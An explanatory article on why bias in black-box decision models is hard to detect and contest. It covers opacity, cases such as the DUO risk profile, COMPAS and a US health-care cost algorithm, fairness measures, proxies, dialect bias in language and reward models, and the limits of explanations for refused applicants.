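# Why bias in black-box models is hard to detect and challenge, and why it is hardest for communities with little say in their design

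## What are black-box models, bias and audits?

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow, because the workings are secret, too complex, or both. Employers use such models to choose whom to interview, banks to decide whom to lend to, and welfare agencies to pick which claimants to investigate. If a model treats one group worse than others, people in that group mostly see only their own results. An applicant who is refused a loan does not know how the model scored anyone else, and she may not know that the bank used a model.

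### Learned weights and written rules

A model here is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a score, a label or a piece of text. The older way to make one is to write rules. A lender might tell its staff to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income. Anyone who reads that rule can see who it excludes and dispute the 40 per cent limit.

A trained model comes about differently. The developer collects past cases whose outcomes are known, say 100,000 loans with a note of who repaid, and picks a general formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. In the simplest version the formula is a weighted sum:

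score = (w₁ × income) + (w₂ × debts) + (w₃ × years in current job)

The weights start at arbitrary values. Training software compares the formula's predictions with what happened, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. Debts get whatever weight best fits the past, including any unfairness in how the bank used to lend, and nobody decides how much they should count.

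A person can read a finished model with three inputs and see what drives it. A neural network combines thousands or billions of weighted sums, with each layer feeding the next, so a single weight means very little by itself. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights each for one of the simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

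### Secrecy and complexity are separate obstacles

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state hides how a system works to protect a trade secret or stop people gaming it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is a mismatch between how a machine-learned model computes and how people reason. Burrell's example was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would explain how to spot an 8 by describing loops and strokes, but the network does not divide the task into steps of that sort, so even an expert who can see every weight does not get an explanation from them.

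Several of the most notorious black-box systems were simple enough to work through by hand, but secrecy hid how they worked. Discussions of black boxes tend to focus on the mismatch instead.

Between 2012 and 2023, for example, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose which students to check for abuse of the grant for those living away from their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the profile as a written rule with three inputs: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. DUO scored more than 350,000 students with it. Most of the lawyers Amnesty International interviewed for *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) had represented students against DUO without knowing that a risk profile existed. When DUO described the profile to students, it left out the type of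 education.

Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula in an Excel spreadsheet to set yearly care budgets for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and some of them saw their budgets fall by 20 or 30 per cent. When asked why, officials said the formula was a trade secret. Stanley (2017) reports in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* that a judge ordered the state to disclose it. Experts hired by the American Civil Liberties Union then found that the formula's makers had discarded two-thirds of their historical records as faulty, and that the formula had basic statistical flaws. The lack of literacy Burrell describes also existed inside the agency. Each official who testified about how the formula turned answers into a dollar figure said that some other official would know. The flaws produced arbitrary budgets, and nobody measured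 a gap between groups, but the same secrecy would have hidden bias just as well.

Some governments have withheld one part of how a tool works. Britain's Home Office used a tool to sort visa applicants into green, amber and red, partly by nationality, until August 2020, when it suspended the tool in the face of a legal challenge (BBC, *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*). Computer Weekly reported that the department admitted to having a list of countries it considered riskier but would not name them. The department also rejected the campaigners' description of the tool as racist.

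COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, best shows how much damage secrecy alone can do. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) treat "complicated" and "proprietary" as two distinct faults in it. COMPAS uses 137 questionnaire variables, which makes data-entry errors likely and hard to find. But according to the company's documentation, the last step is only a weighted sum. For violent reoffending, it combines age, age at first arrest, and scores for history of violence, education and work, and past non-compliance, using weights that the company does not publish.

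Outsiders still disagree about whether that weighted sum is racially biased, because they lack the few numbers that would settle it. The news organisation ProPublica concluded in 2016 that Black defendants received higher scores even after allowing for criminal history and sex. Rudin and her co-authors object that this analysis assumed the score changes with age along a straight line, as the documentation states. Their partial reconstruction suggests a bent line that is steeper for the young, and after they subtracted it, the score no longer necessarily depended on race. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can confirm this reconstruction.

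The two obstacles need different remedies. A court order was enough to get the Idaho spreadsheet disclosed, but the same order against the maker of a large neural network would produce billions of weights that nobody can interpret.

### Bias as a measurement and bias as a wrong

Statisticians and lawyers use the word "bias" differently. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes both uses. In statistics, bias is an error that pushes results systematically one way, unlike random error, which evens out. In US discrimination law, courts look for disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a trait such as race or sex, or for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls disproportionately on one group. Popular and scholarly writing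 often doesn't distinguish between these meanings. For example, Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the term for unjust, inaccurate and merely "disparate" results.

Bias, as a measurement, is a systematic shift in a model's outputs linked to a group or trait. Whether the shift is unfair or unlawful is a separate question. European law allows a practice that disadvantages a protected group if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A person can also be wronged in a way that no comparison of groups will reveal. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of "screen out" under US disability law, where someone does badly on an assessment because of a disability and loses the job. An online test might pass disabled and non-disabled applicants at the same overall rate and still shut out a blind applicant who cannot see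 it.

A protected attribute is a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In the US, federal employment law covers race, colour, religion, sex, national origin and disability, among others. Holstege and colleagues list the main grounds in European Union law, which overlap with these and also include age, sexual orientation, and whether someone is married or has a family. Legislators leave some traits off these lists. DUO openly gave vocational students higher risk scores than university students, and Amnesty International argues that this was discrimination by social and economic position. However, Dutch equal-treatment law did not name education level as a ground, and the official apology concerned students with a non-European migration background, a trait the rule did not include. The rule affected them through proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about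 a protected attribute.

### Two measures and some arithmetic

The commonest way to put a number on bias is to compare how often a model decides in favour of each group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates:

gap = | favourable rate in group A − favourable rate in group B |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer's model selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 38 of 100 from another, the gap between the rates is 50 − 38 = 12 percentage points, and the second group's impact ratio is 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76.

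US hiring guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, so a ratio of 0.76 counts as evidence. Courts also consider statistical significance, which means asking whether chance alone could easily have produced the difference. With only 100 applicants in each group, it could have.

The gap and the ratio can lead to different conclusions. If the model had selected 90 and 78 applicants, the gap would still be 12 points, but the ratio would be 0.87, which is above the threshold. The result also depends on which outcome is counted. DUO's profile was twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background "high risk" as students of Dutch descent, according to Ad Valvas, the news site of VU Amsterdam. If the rates were, hypothetically, 20 and 10 per cent, someone counting flagged students would find one group flagged at double the rate, but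 someone counting the students who weren't flagged would compare 80 per cent with 90, get a ratio of 0.89, and pass the system.

### Fairness measures can conflict

A gap in selection rates does not measure whether the decisions were correct, and the measures that do can contradict each other. The argument over the COMPAS tool arose partly because the two sides used different measures. ProPublica measured how often people who did not go on to reoffend had been wrongly marked as high risk. The tool's developer, then called Northpointe, measured how often people marked as high risk did reoffend.

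An invented example shows why both sides can be right. Of 100 defendants in one group, 50 will reoffend, compared with 20 of 100 in a second group. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 16 reoffend. The demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the shares flagged, is therefore 30 percentage points. In both groups, 80 per cent of flags are correct and the tool catches 80 per cent of reoffenders, so it treats the groups equally by those two measures. But it wrongly flags 20 per cent of people who do not reoffend in the first group (10 of 50) and only 5 per cent in the second (4 of 80). Whenever reoffending rates differ between groups and the tool makes mistakes, no adjustment can equalise the share of flags that are correct, the share of reoffenders caught and the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged all at once.

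Other measures compare individuals. Birhane's entry describes one under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's race or gender been different and all other relevant facts unchanged. A model can pass that test and still select groups at very different rates.

An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice. Holstege and colleagues chose demographic parity for DUO because European law on indirect discrimination concerns a practice's adverse effect on different groups. This measure is also practical because it needs only the model's decisions. Measures of error need the truth about each student, which an agency generally learns only for the people it investigates. Rudin and colleagues would respond to the conflict by putting transparency first, arguing that people can debate a model's fairness far more easily once they can see the model.

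### Who audits, and with what access

An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated standard. The idea came to computing from research on discrimination. In these studies, two testers who differ only in, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers record how the landlord treats each of them, repeating this with many pairs. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, traces how this research led to a 2014 proposal by Christian Sandvig and colleagues to audit algorithms in similar ways.

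A developer's own staff may carry out an audit, or outsiders may. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists paid firms, standards bodies, regulators, academics and civil-society groups among the outsiders. When Casper, Ezell and colleagues surveyed the practice in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), developers did most of the evaluation of proprietary systems themselves and chose what to publish. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine AI systems as a whole, says an audit requires an independent auditor and a set standard. But most of the audits it collected had no external, independent auditor, and about two-thirds were concepts or proposals.

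What an auditor can find depends partly on their access to the model. With outside (black-box) access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With inside (white-box) access, the auditor can examine or alter the model's weights and internal activity. Some forms of access fall in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind a yes or no. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that most published audits of online platforms work from outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least outside access, because it provides evidence about the actual system in use. Casper and colleagues think outside access is not enough for a rigorous audit, because no one can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs.

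Neither kind of access includes the records around a model, such as its training data, its documentation and the company's own test results. It also leaves out information about the people the model has been used to assess, which can matter most for detecting bias. The DUO rule was short enough to read in a minute, but to show whom it affected, the auditors needed DUO's files on nearly 300,000 students and figures on their origins from the national statistics office. Goyal and colleagues found something similar when they estimated the demographic parity gap of 1,650 small classifiers in simulation. More queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access did. Those classifiers had only five inputs, so the result may not apply to large models.

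### Noticing, proving and changing

People have to notice a bias, prove it, and get it changed. These separate tasks often fall to different people, and what helps with one may be useless for the next. They roughly parallel Kun's account of accountability, in which a forum must be able to obtain information from those responsible, discuss it with them, and impose sanctions.

At DUO, years passed between the suspicion of bias and the proof. Amnesty International's account shows that some people noticed the unequal treatment, although Holstege and colleagues write that it went unnoticed for over a decade. In 2020 the agency accidentally sent one email to a student and 28 others with every address visible, and the student saw that nearly all the surnames were non-Dutch. This was grounds for suspicion but far from proof. The student's lawyer raised possible bias with DUO, which replied that its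 criteria were objective. The lawyer then raised it in court, but the judges did not look into the profile. The minister suspended the system in June 2023, after press reports, and the research that confirmed the discrimination came out in March 2024. In November 2024 the government announced that it would reverse the decisions based on the profile and repay the students.

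## How does a model come to disadvantage a group when no rule says so?

People at DUO chose the three inputs in its student risk profile and wrote the rule that combined them. A trained model can disadvantage a group without anyone writing such a rule. Its developers pick an outcome to predict, gather past cases, select inputs and, for a chatbot, train the model further on judgements of its answers. Bias can enter at any of these steps, even when everyone involved means to treat people equally.

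### The choice of what to predict

A developer has to choose an outcome in past records to stand for a vague aim, such as finding the patients who most need help. This outcome is the label, and the model learns to predict it. If the label is a worse measure of the aim for one group than for another, a model that predicts the label perfectly will still be biased.

The best-known case is a commercial tool that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for their data-science course. Unlike most outsiders, Obermeyer's team had access to the tool's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted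 and the patients' later medical records. Using data from 2013 to 2015, they compared 6,079 patients at one large academic hospital who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white.

The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

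The tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system. They then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

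The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the label was cost and 26.7 per cent Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Both models predicted reasonably well, so a routine accuracy check would not have exposed the problem.

Optum, the company behind the tool, told Undark that the study "grossly mischaracterized" a cost predictor based on one health system's incorrect use of it. Obermeyer agreed that the tool was unbiased as a predictor of cost, but disputed that only one hospital had misused it. The study gives some support for his view, since an actuaries' review had also judged the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted cost. The same scores could be fair for forecasting a budget but biased for allocating nurses, so nobody could have found the bias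 without knowing how the hospital used them.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the model was trained to predict a combination of cost and health instead, the excess fell to 7,758.

### Past decisions used as labels

Sometimes the label a model is trained to predict is a human decision. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring tools predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, and that policing tools predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look.

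Suppose a welfare agency has 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, and 50 people in each group commit fraud. Investigators check 40 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, choosing at random within each, and catch every fraudster they check. They find 20 in the first group and 10 in the second. If the agency trains a model on all 2,000 records and counts everyone it didn't catch as honest, the model will rate the first group as twice as risky as the second. Tests on records held back from training will seem to confirm this, because those records contain the same error. If the agency then uses the model's scores to decide whom to check, its next batch of records will be skewed in the same direction.

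Training only on the people investigators checked would avoid the error in this example, since 20 out of 400 and 10 out of 200 are both 5 per cent. But this works because the investigators chose whom to check at random, which real investigators seldom do.

### Thin and filtered data

Training reduces the average error over all cases, so a small group has little effect on the weights. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the data, an adjustment that lowers the error by 1 point for everyone else and raises it by 50 points for that group still lowers the average error by 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 points. The software will make that adjustment unless somebody has programmed it to count each group's error separately.

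Language models learn from huge collections of text, mostly from the web, and some ways of writing are rare in them. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar, which many linguists call African American Language. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open collections for it. In the general-purpose ones, an automatic classifier labelled between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents as African American English.

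These figures are rough, because the classifier was built on tweets. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection, and found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents the classifier picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share may be even lower, then, although the classifier may also have missed some documents. Of the documents that did contain the dialect, the annotators thought about half were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things.

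Filtering makes the shortage worse. Developers use software to remove web pages that look offensive, badly written or not in English. When Deas and colleagues gave 16 such filters equal numbers of documents in African American English and in mainstream English, 13 were more likely to remove the African American English. A list of banned words can also remove more of one group's writing without mentioning race. By the paper's counts, C4's list removed about 37 per cent of the documents that the classifier had labelled as African American English, compared with about 8 per cent of all documents.

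### Proxies

Deleting a protected attribute from a model's inputs often fails to prevent bias because, as *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains, the remaining inputs can also reflect it. A judge's parole tool might leave out ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which partly reflects how heavily the police watched different groups in the past. The developer must either discard nearly all the data or keep data that is biased.

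Several weak proxies can also add up to a strong one. Take two groups of equal size and three permitted inputs, say postcode, school and shopping habits. Each input alone points to the right group for 80 per cent of people, and their mistakes are independent. If we guess a person's group by majority vote, we are right when all three inputs are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

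The vote is right about 90 per cent of the time, and with five such inputs it would be right 94 per cent of the time. Deleting the group from the data therefore removes very little information about it. Real inputs overlap, so each one adds less than in this example, but a real model may have hundreds of them. A model can learn this vote without anyone programming it. If knowing the group helps to predict the label, training moves towards weights that combine the three inputs in this way, because those weights reduce the error.

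Adebayo and Kagal (2015), in *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models*, describe what a more thorough removal involves. Their audit method deletes one input and then subtracts its trace from each of the others:

x′ = x − [(a · x) ÷ (a · a)] × a

Here a is the list of everyone's values for the deleted input, x is the list for another input, and a · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. After the subtraction, no weighted sum of the adjusted inputs can reproduce a, but a curved relationship can remain. If one group has mostly very low and very high incomes while the other has mostly middle incomes, their averages may match, yet income still helps predict which group a person belongs to. Adebayo and Kagal therefore also include logarithms, powers and other transformed versions of the inputs. They tried the method on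 a European bank's model for setting credit limits, with data on 400,000 customers, and found that the model depended little on gender. Data may contain proxies that have little effect on a model's results.

When the input is text, the writing itself is a proxy for the writer's group. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine open language models the same questions in standard American English and in African American English. From each model's internal values at the point of answering, a simple classifier identified the dialect at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing a writer's name and race from a document would leave the dialect in place. But a model can contain information without using it, so this result alone is not evidence of unequal treatment.

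### Later training on preferences

Chatbots usually go through another stage of training. People pick the better answer from each pair, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score those answers higher. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. The scores are meant to represent human preferences, but *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups and can reward harmful stereotypes.

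*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. It used software rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into the dialect. On the translations, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 scored the translated answers lower than the originals. Even when the prompt was in African American English, all 17 scored a reply in standard English higher. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six finished language models also favor standard English.

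The finding that reward models score African American English lower than standard English is well supported for machine translations but much less clear for text that people wrote. On 2,365 human-written pairs, six reward models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant difference. Both tests are imperfect, because the translations can sound unnatural and the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models are not built to score.

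Elle later paired one correct answer with a question in each dialect and ran the pairs through ten reward models. Eight gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect. On average, scores for African American English were lower on programming problems and higher on logic and planning problems, though all the differences were small.

Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model, and some of the reward model's leanings come from that earlier model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two starting models, Llama and Gemma, on identical preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the models built on Llama leaned towards words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma leaned towards words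 about love and relationships. The gap narrowed as the researchers added data, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. With a third starting model, Qwen, that many comparisons did not close the gap. The study examined values, not the treatment of social groups, but it shows that later training may not erase what a model learned earlier.

A bias in the reward model does not always reach the chatbot. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a reward model that scored an identical answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Part of this was a constant bonus of about 0.24. The training method compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels out. If two answers score 3.00 and 2.00 under one prompt and 3.24 and 2.24 under the other, the difference is 1.00 both times. The reward model also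 gave a bonus to answers that had been written in response to the same demographic version of the prompt. That bonus does not cancel, and it trains the chatbot to answer different groups differently. An auditor who looked only at the average gap in scores would measure the harmless constant and miss the bias that affects the chatbot.

### Why a learned bias has no single location

A critic of a written rule can point to the line that causes the problem, but a trained model may have no such line. This can happen even in a simple weighted sum. Suppose two inputs, A and B, always have the same value. The scores 2A, A + B and 2B are then identical for everyone, although the weights on A are 2, 1 and 0 respectively. An auditor who finds a weight of zero on postcode therefore can't conclude that postcode has no influence, because another input may carry the same information. Large networks have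 many partly overlapping inputs, so the same behaviour can be spread across their weights in many ways.

The weights that carry a bias usually also help the model make accurate predictions. Past spending, one of the inputs to the health-care tool, helps identify sick patients, but it also reflects who had trouble getting treatment. Because a single weight covers both, reducing it would discard useful information along with the bias.

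Some biases also depend on a combination of inputs. For example, a hiring model might mark applicants down for a two-year career gap only if their last job was part-time. A tester who adds the gap to a full-time worker's CV would see no change, and neither would one who changes the last job to part-time on a CV without a gap. Mothers returning to work are more likely to have both, so the model would mark them down more often. Bias can also depend on how a user presents the inputs. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias against African American English when a model rated two texts together than when it rated each separately.

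Elle looked for the source of the dialect gap at each stage of building a language model. One possible source was the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces before the model processes it, because it tends to split African American English into more pieces. Elle tested nine models with every text split into single characters, which removes that difference. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the tokenizer could not be the whole explanation.

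Elle then measured how each text would change a model's weights if the model trained on it. Versions of the same question in standard English and African American English changed the weights in less similar directions than two unrelated questions in standard English did (an average similarity of 0.35 against 0.57). This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because language models learn to predict wording, and unrelated questions in the same formal style may share more wording habits than a question and its translation. Still, the models answered about 3 percentage points less accurately in African American English, a bigger loss than random typing errors or translation into other languages caused. Elle concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. Because the study involved no model training of its own, its results cannot show how much each stage contributes.

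### When a correlated input is truly predictive

Lenders and other users of models can fairly object that an input may correlate with a group and still be more than a proxy for it. Income, for example, differs between groups and also affects whether people can repay a loan. A lender that ignored it would make more bad loans, some to people the debt would hurt.

A lender can tell the cases apart by checking whether the input still predicts the outcome among members of the same group. Suppose 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B repay their loans, wherever they live. The north of a city is 80 per cent group A and the south is 20 per cent, with group B making up the rest of each. Overall repayment is then 88 per cent in the north and 82 per cent in the south, so postcode predicts repayment. Within either group, though, northerners and southerners repay at the same rate, so postcode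 is only a proxy for group membership. If southerners repaid less often within both groups, postcode would add information of its own. Many inputs will act partly as a proxy and partly as a separate source of information, and the lender can check only if it knows its customers' groups.

This check assumes that the recorded outcome is a sound measure, and in the health-care case it wasn't. Past spending would have passed as a predictive input because it did predict future spending. A second measure of the outcome, which depended less on how much care patients had received, exposed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues took patients to whom the model gave equal scores, compared their blood pressure, blood sugar and other signs of disease, and found that the Black patients were less healthy. If an input predicts the recorded outcome but not a measure like this, it is reflecting a flaw in the recorded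 outcome.

A model can disadvantage a group even when its outcome measure is sound. Kusner and Loftus give the example of employers who are less willing to hire disabled people, which makes it harder for those people to repay loans. Disability would then predict default because employers discriminate. To separate the effect of discrimination from other causes, a researcher needs a causal model, and Kusner and Loftus warn that several such models can usually fit the same data. Choosing between them takes experiments and knowledge of the setting. A researcher can easily change the name on a patient's file to suggest a different ethnicity, but few other aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change, so these experiments can understate discrimination.

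## Does an explanation tell a refused person whether bias played a part?

An explanation usually doesn't tell a refused person whether bias played a part, because a group disparity shows up only in a comparison, and explanations rarely include one. Obermeyer's team found the bias in the health-care tool by comparing nearly 50,000 patients. A refused person sees only her own result and perhaps a few reasons for it, and those reasons can all be true even if the model treats her group worse than others.

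### One result and nothing to compare it with

Many applicants do not know that a model assessed them. In a survey of 2,950 job seekers by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, 70 per cent said nobody had clearly told them beforehand that AI would evaluate them (Recruiting Headlines, *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*). But a Harvard careers adviser told Axios (2026) that candidates now assume "every rejection is automated". Recruiters handle about 291 applications for each hire, so even a fair system would reject nearly everyone.

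A single rejection is therefore weak evidence of bias. Take the employer from the first section, whose model selected 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 38 of 100 from another. It rejected 62 people in the second group. At the first group's rate it would have rejected 50, so the gap accounts for 12 of the 62 rejections, but nobody can tell which 12. Suppose one of the 62 had thought it equally likely that the model was biased (rejecting 62 per cent of her group) or fair (rejecting 50 per cent). After her rejection, the probability that it is biased is

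0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.50) = 0.55

Her suspicion should rise from 50 to 55 per cent. More rejections would raise it further, but if the employers all use the same vendor's model, the increase would be smaller than she might think.

Comparing results with a friend may not help much either. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) and found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. If a friend with the same qualifications gets through, the difference could be due to bias or chance. The platforms gave little or no explanation of how they arrived at a score.

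### Ranked reasons, feature scores and counterfactuals

US credit law requires lenders to send rejected applicants a notice of the main reasons, in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes how lenders may choose these reasons. One method in the official guidance is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so if the notice lists "length of residence", she may have to guess that hers was too short.

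Data scientists more often use feature attributions, which divide a model's score among its inputs. The most popular method, SHAP, starts from a typical applicant, swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each detail makes. Suppose a typical applicant scores 60. Swapping in the real applicant's income alone lowers the score to 50, swapping in her postcode alone lowers it to 55, and swapping in both lowers it to 40. Income lowers the score by 10 points if it goes in first and 15 if it goes in second, so SHAP assigns it the average, −12.5. Postcode lowers the score by 5 or 10 points and is assigned −7.5, so the two attributions add up to the full 20-point shortfall.

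The −7.5 does not show whether postcode matters because it helps predict repayment or because it stands in for race. LIME, another common method, has the same limitation. It varies the applicant's details slightly and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's answers. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, objects that neither method separates proxies from legitimate qualifications. If the developer has removed race from the inputs, SHAP cannot assign it a value. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, argues more broadly that after-the-fact methods with only outside access to a model cannot reliably certify that it is fair.

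Most applicants would struggle with a list of such numbers anyway. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the result. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, software searches for the smallest change to the applicant's details that produces the desired decision. It measures the size of a change as

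distance = sum over all inputs of (change in the input ÷ that input's typical spread)

If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and time in a job by two years, a £5,000 raise and one more year in the job both count as a change of 0.5. This equivalence comes from the data, and the applicant may find one change harder than the other. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who changes jobs to earn more also resets her time in the job, and may be turned down again.

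A counterfactual can also be accurate and still hide discrimination. Imagine a lender whose model requires an income of £30,000 from group A and £35,000 from group B. The lender refuses a woman in group B who earns £32,000 and tells her that she would have qualified with £35,000. This advice will work if she follows it, but she has no way of knowing that an applicant in group A with the same income got the loan.

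A counterfactual can sometimes reveal bias. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. When they searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average predicted score, the changes for Black students included switching their race to white. This was direct evidence that the network used race. But they warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

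### Reasons that look neutral

People may miss bias even when an explanation names the input responsible. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 online participants to judge loan applications with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In the first round, each participant saw applications from five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men but only two of the women would repay on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Some also saw a chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant.

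Participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but a chart that included the university instead made no significant difference. In both cases, participants who saw the charts approved fewer women, perhaps because the charts helped them rationalise the model's predictions.

The researchers then told participants that the model had favoured men, and told some of them which colleges were attended mostly by women. Participants who learned both facts were more likely to see the proxy bias as unfair, but their own decisions became fairer only if they also had the charts. The experiment used invented genders and universities. Its participants were also in a better position than a rejected applicant, because they reviewed ten applications and were eventually told about the bias. A rejected applicant sees only her own case and has to work out for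 herself what "university" might stand for.

A lender or employer could check her case more directly. Barach's method rescores each applicant after setting protected attributes and their known proxies to the values of the favoured group:

shift = actual score − score with those inputs changed

If the decision changes too, the software flags it for review. In a test that used US census records in place of job applications, reviewing 5 per cent of decisions was enough to find 55 per cent of the applicants the method counted as harmed. Because the same rescoring defined who was harmed, this result shows that the method ranks cases efficiently, but not that it catches all discrimination. The method will miss proxies that nobody listed. An applicant can't run the check herself unless she can submit altered applications to the model.

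### When a language model writes the explanation

Companies can use language models to turn rules or SHAP values into readable letters, but the letters can leave out some of the reasons for a refusal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US public housing and food assistance. One family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which ruled them out. A model told them only about the assets. If they reduced their assets and reapplied, the agency would refuse them again because of the home.

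The study found 17,859 explanations that fully covered one correct reason for a refusal with several grounds. In 37 per cent of them, no change to anything the explanation cited would have reversed the decision. The best models gave people something they could usefully change in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. The study was not about discrimination, but it shows why a true reason does not rule out bias. If a decision has both a legitimate ground and a discriminatory one, a letter can cite only the legitimate one and contain no false statement.

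The letters themselves can also differ between groups. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used five language models to explain unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees and students, with each person's protected attributes included, left out or swapped for another group's. When the models had these attributes, they gave some historically disadvantaged groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Leaving the attributes out mostly solved this. However, the models still made plausible but false statements about certain details, such as particular values in a person's file, which were more common in some groups than in others.

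An applicant would need to see someone else's letter to notice any of this. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a system rejects two equally qualified candidates but gives one detailed advice and the other a curt sentence. Comparing only the decisions would not reveal this difference.

### Biases that models do not mention

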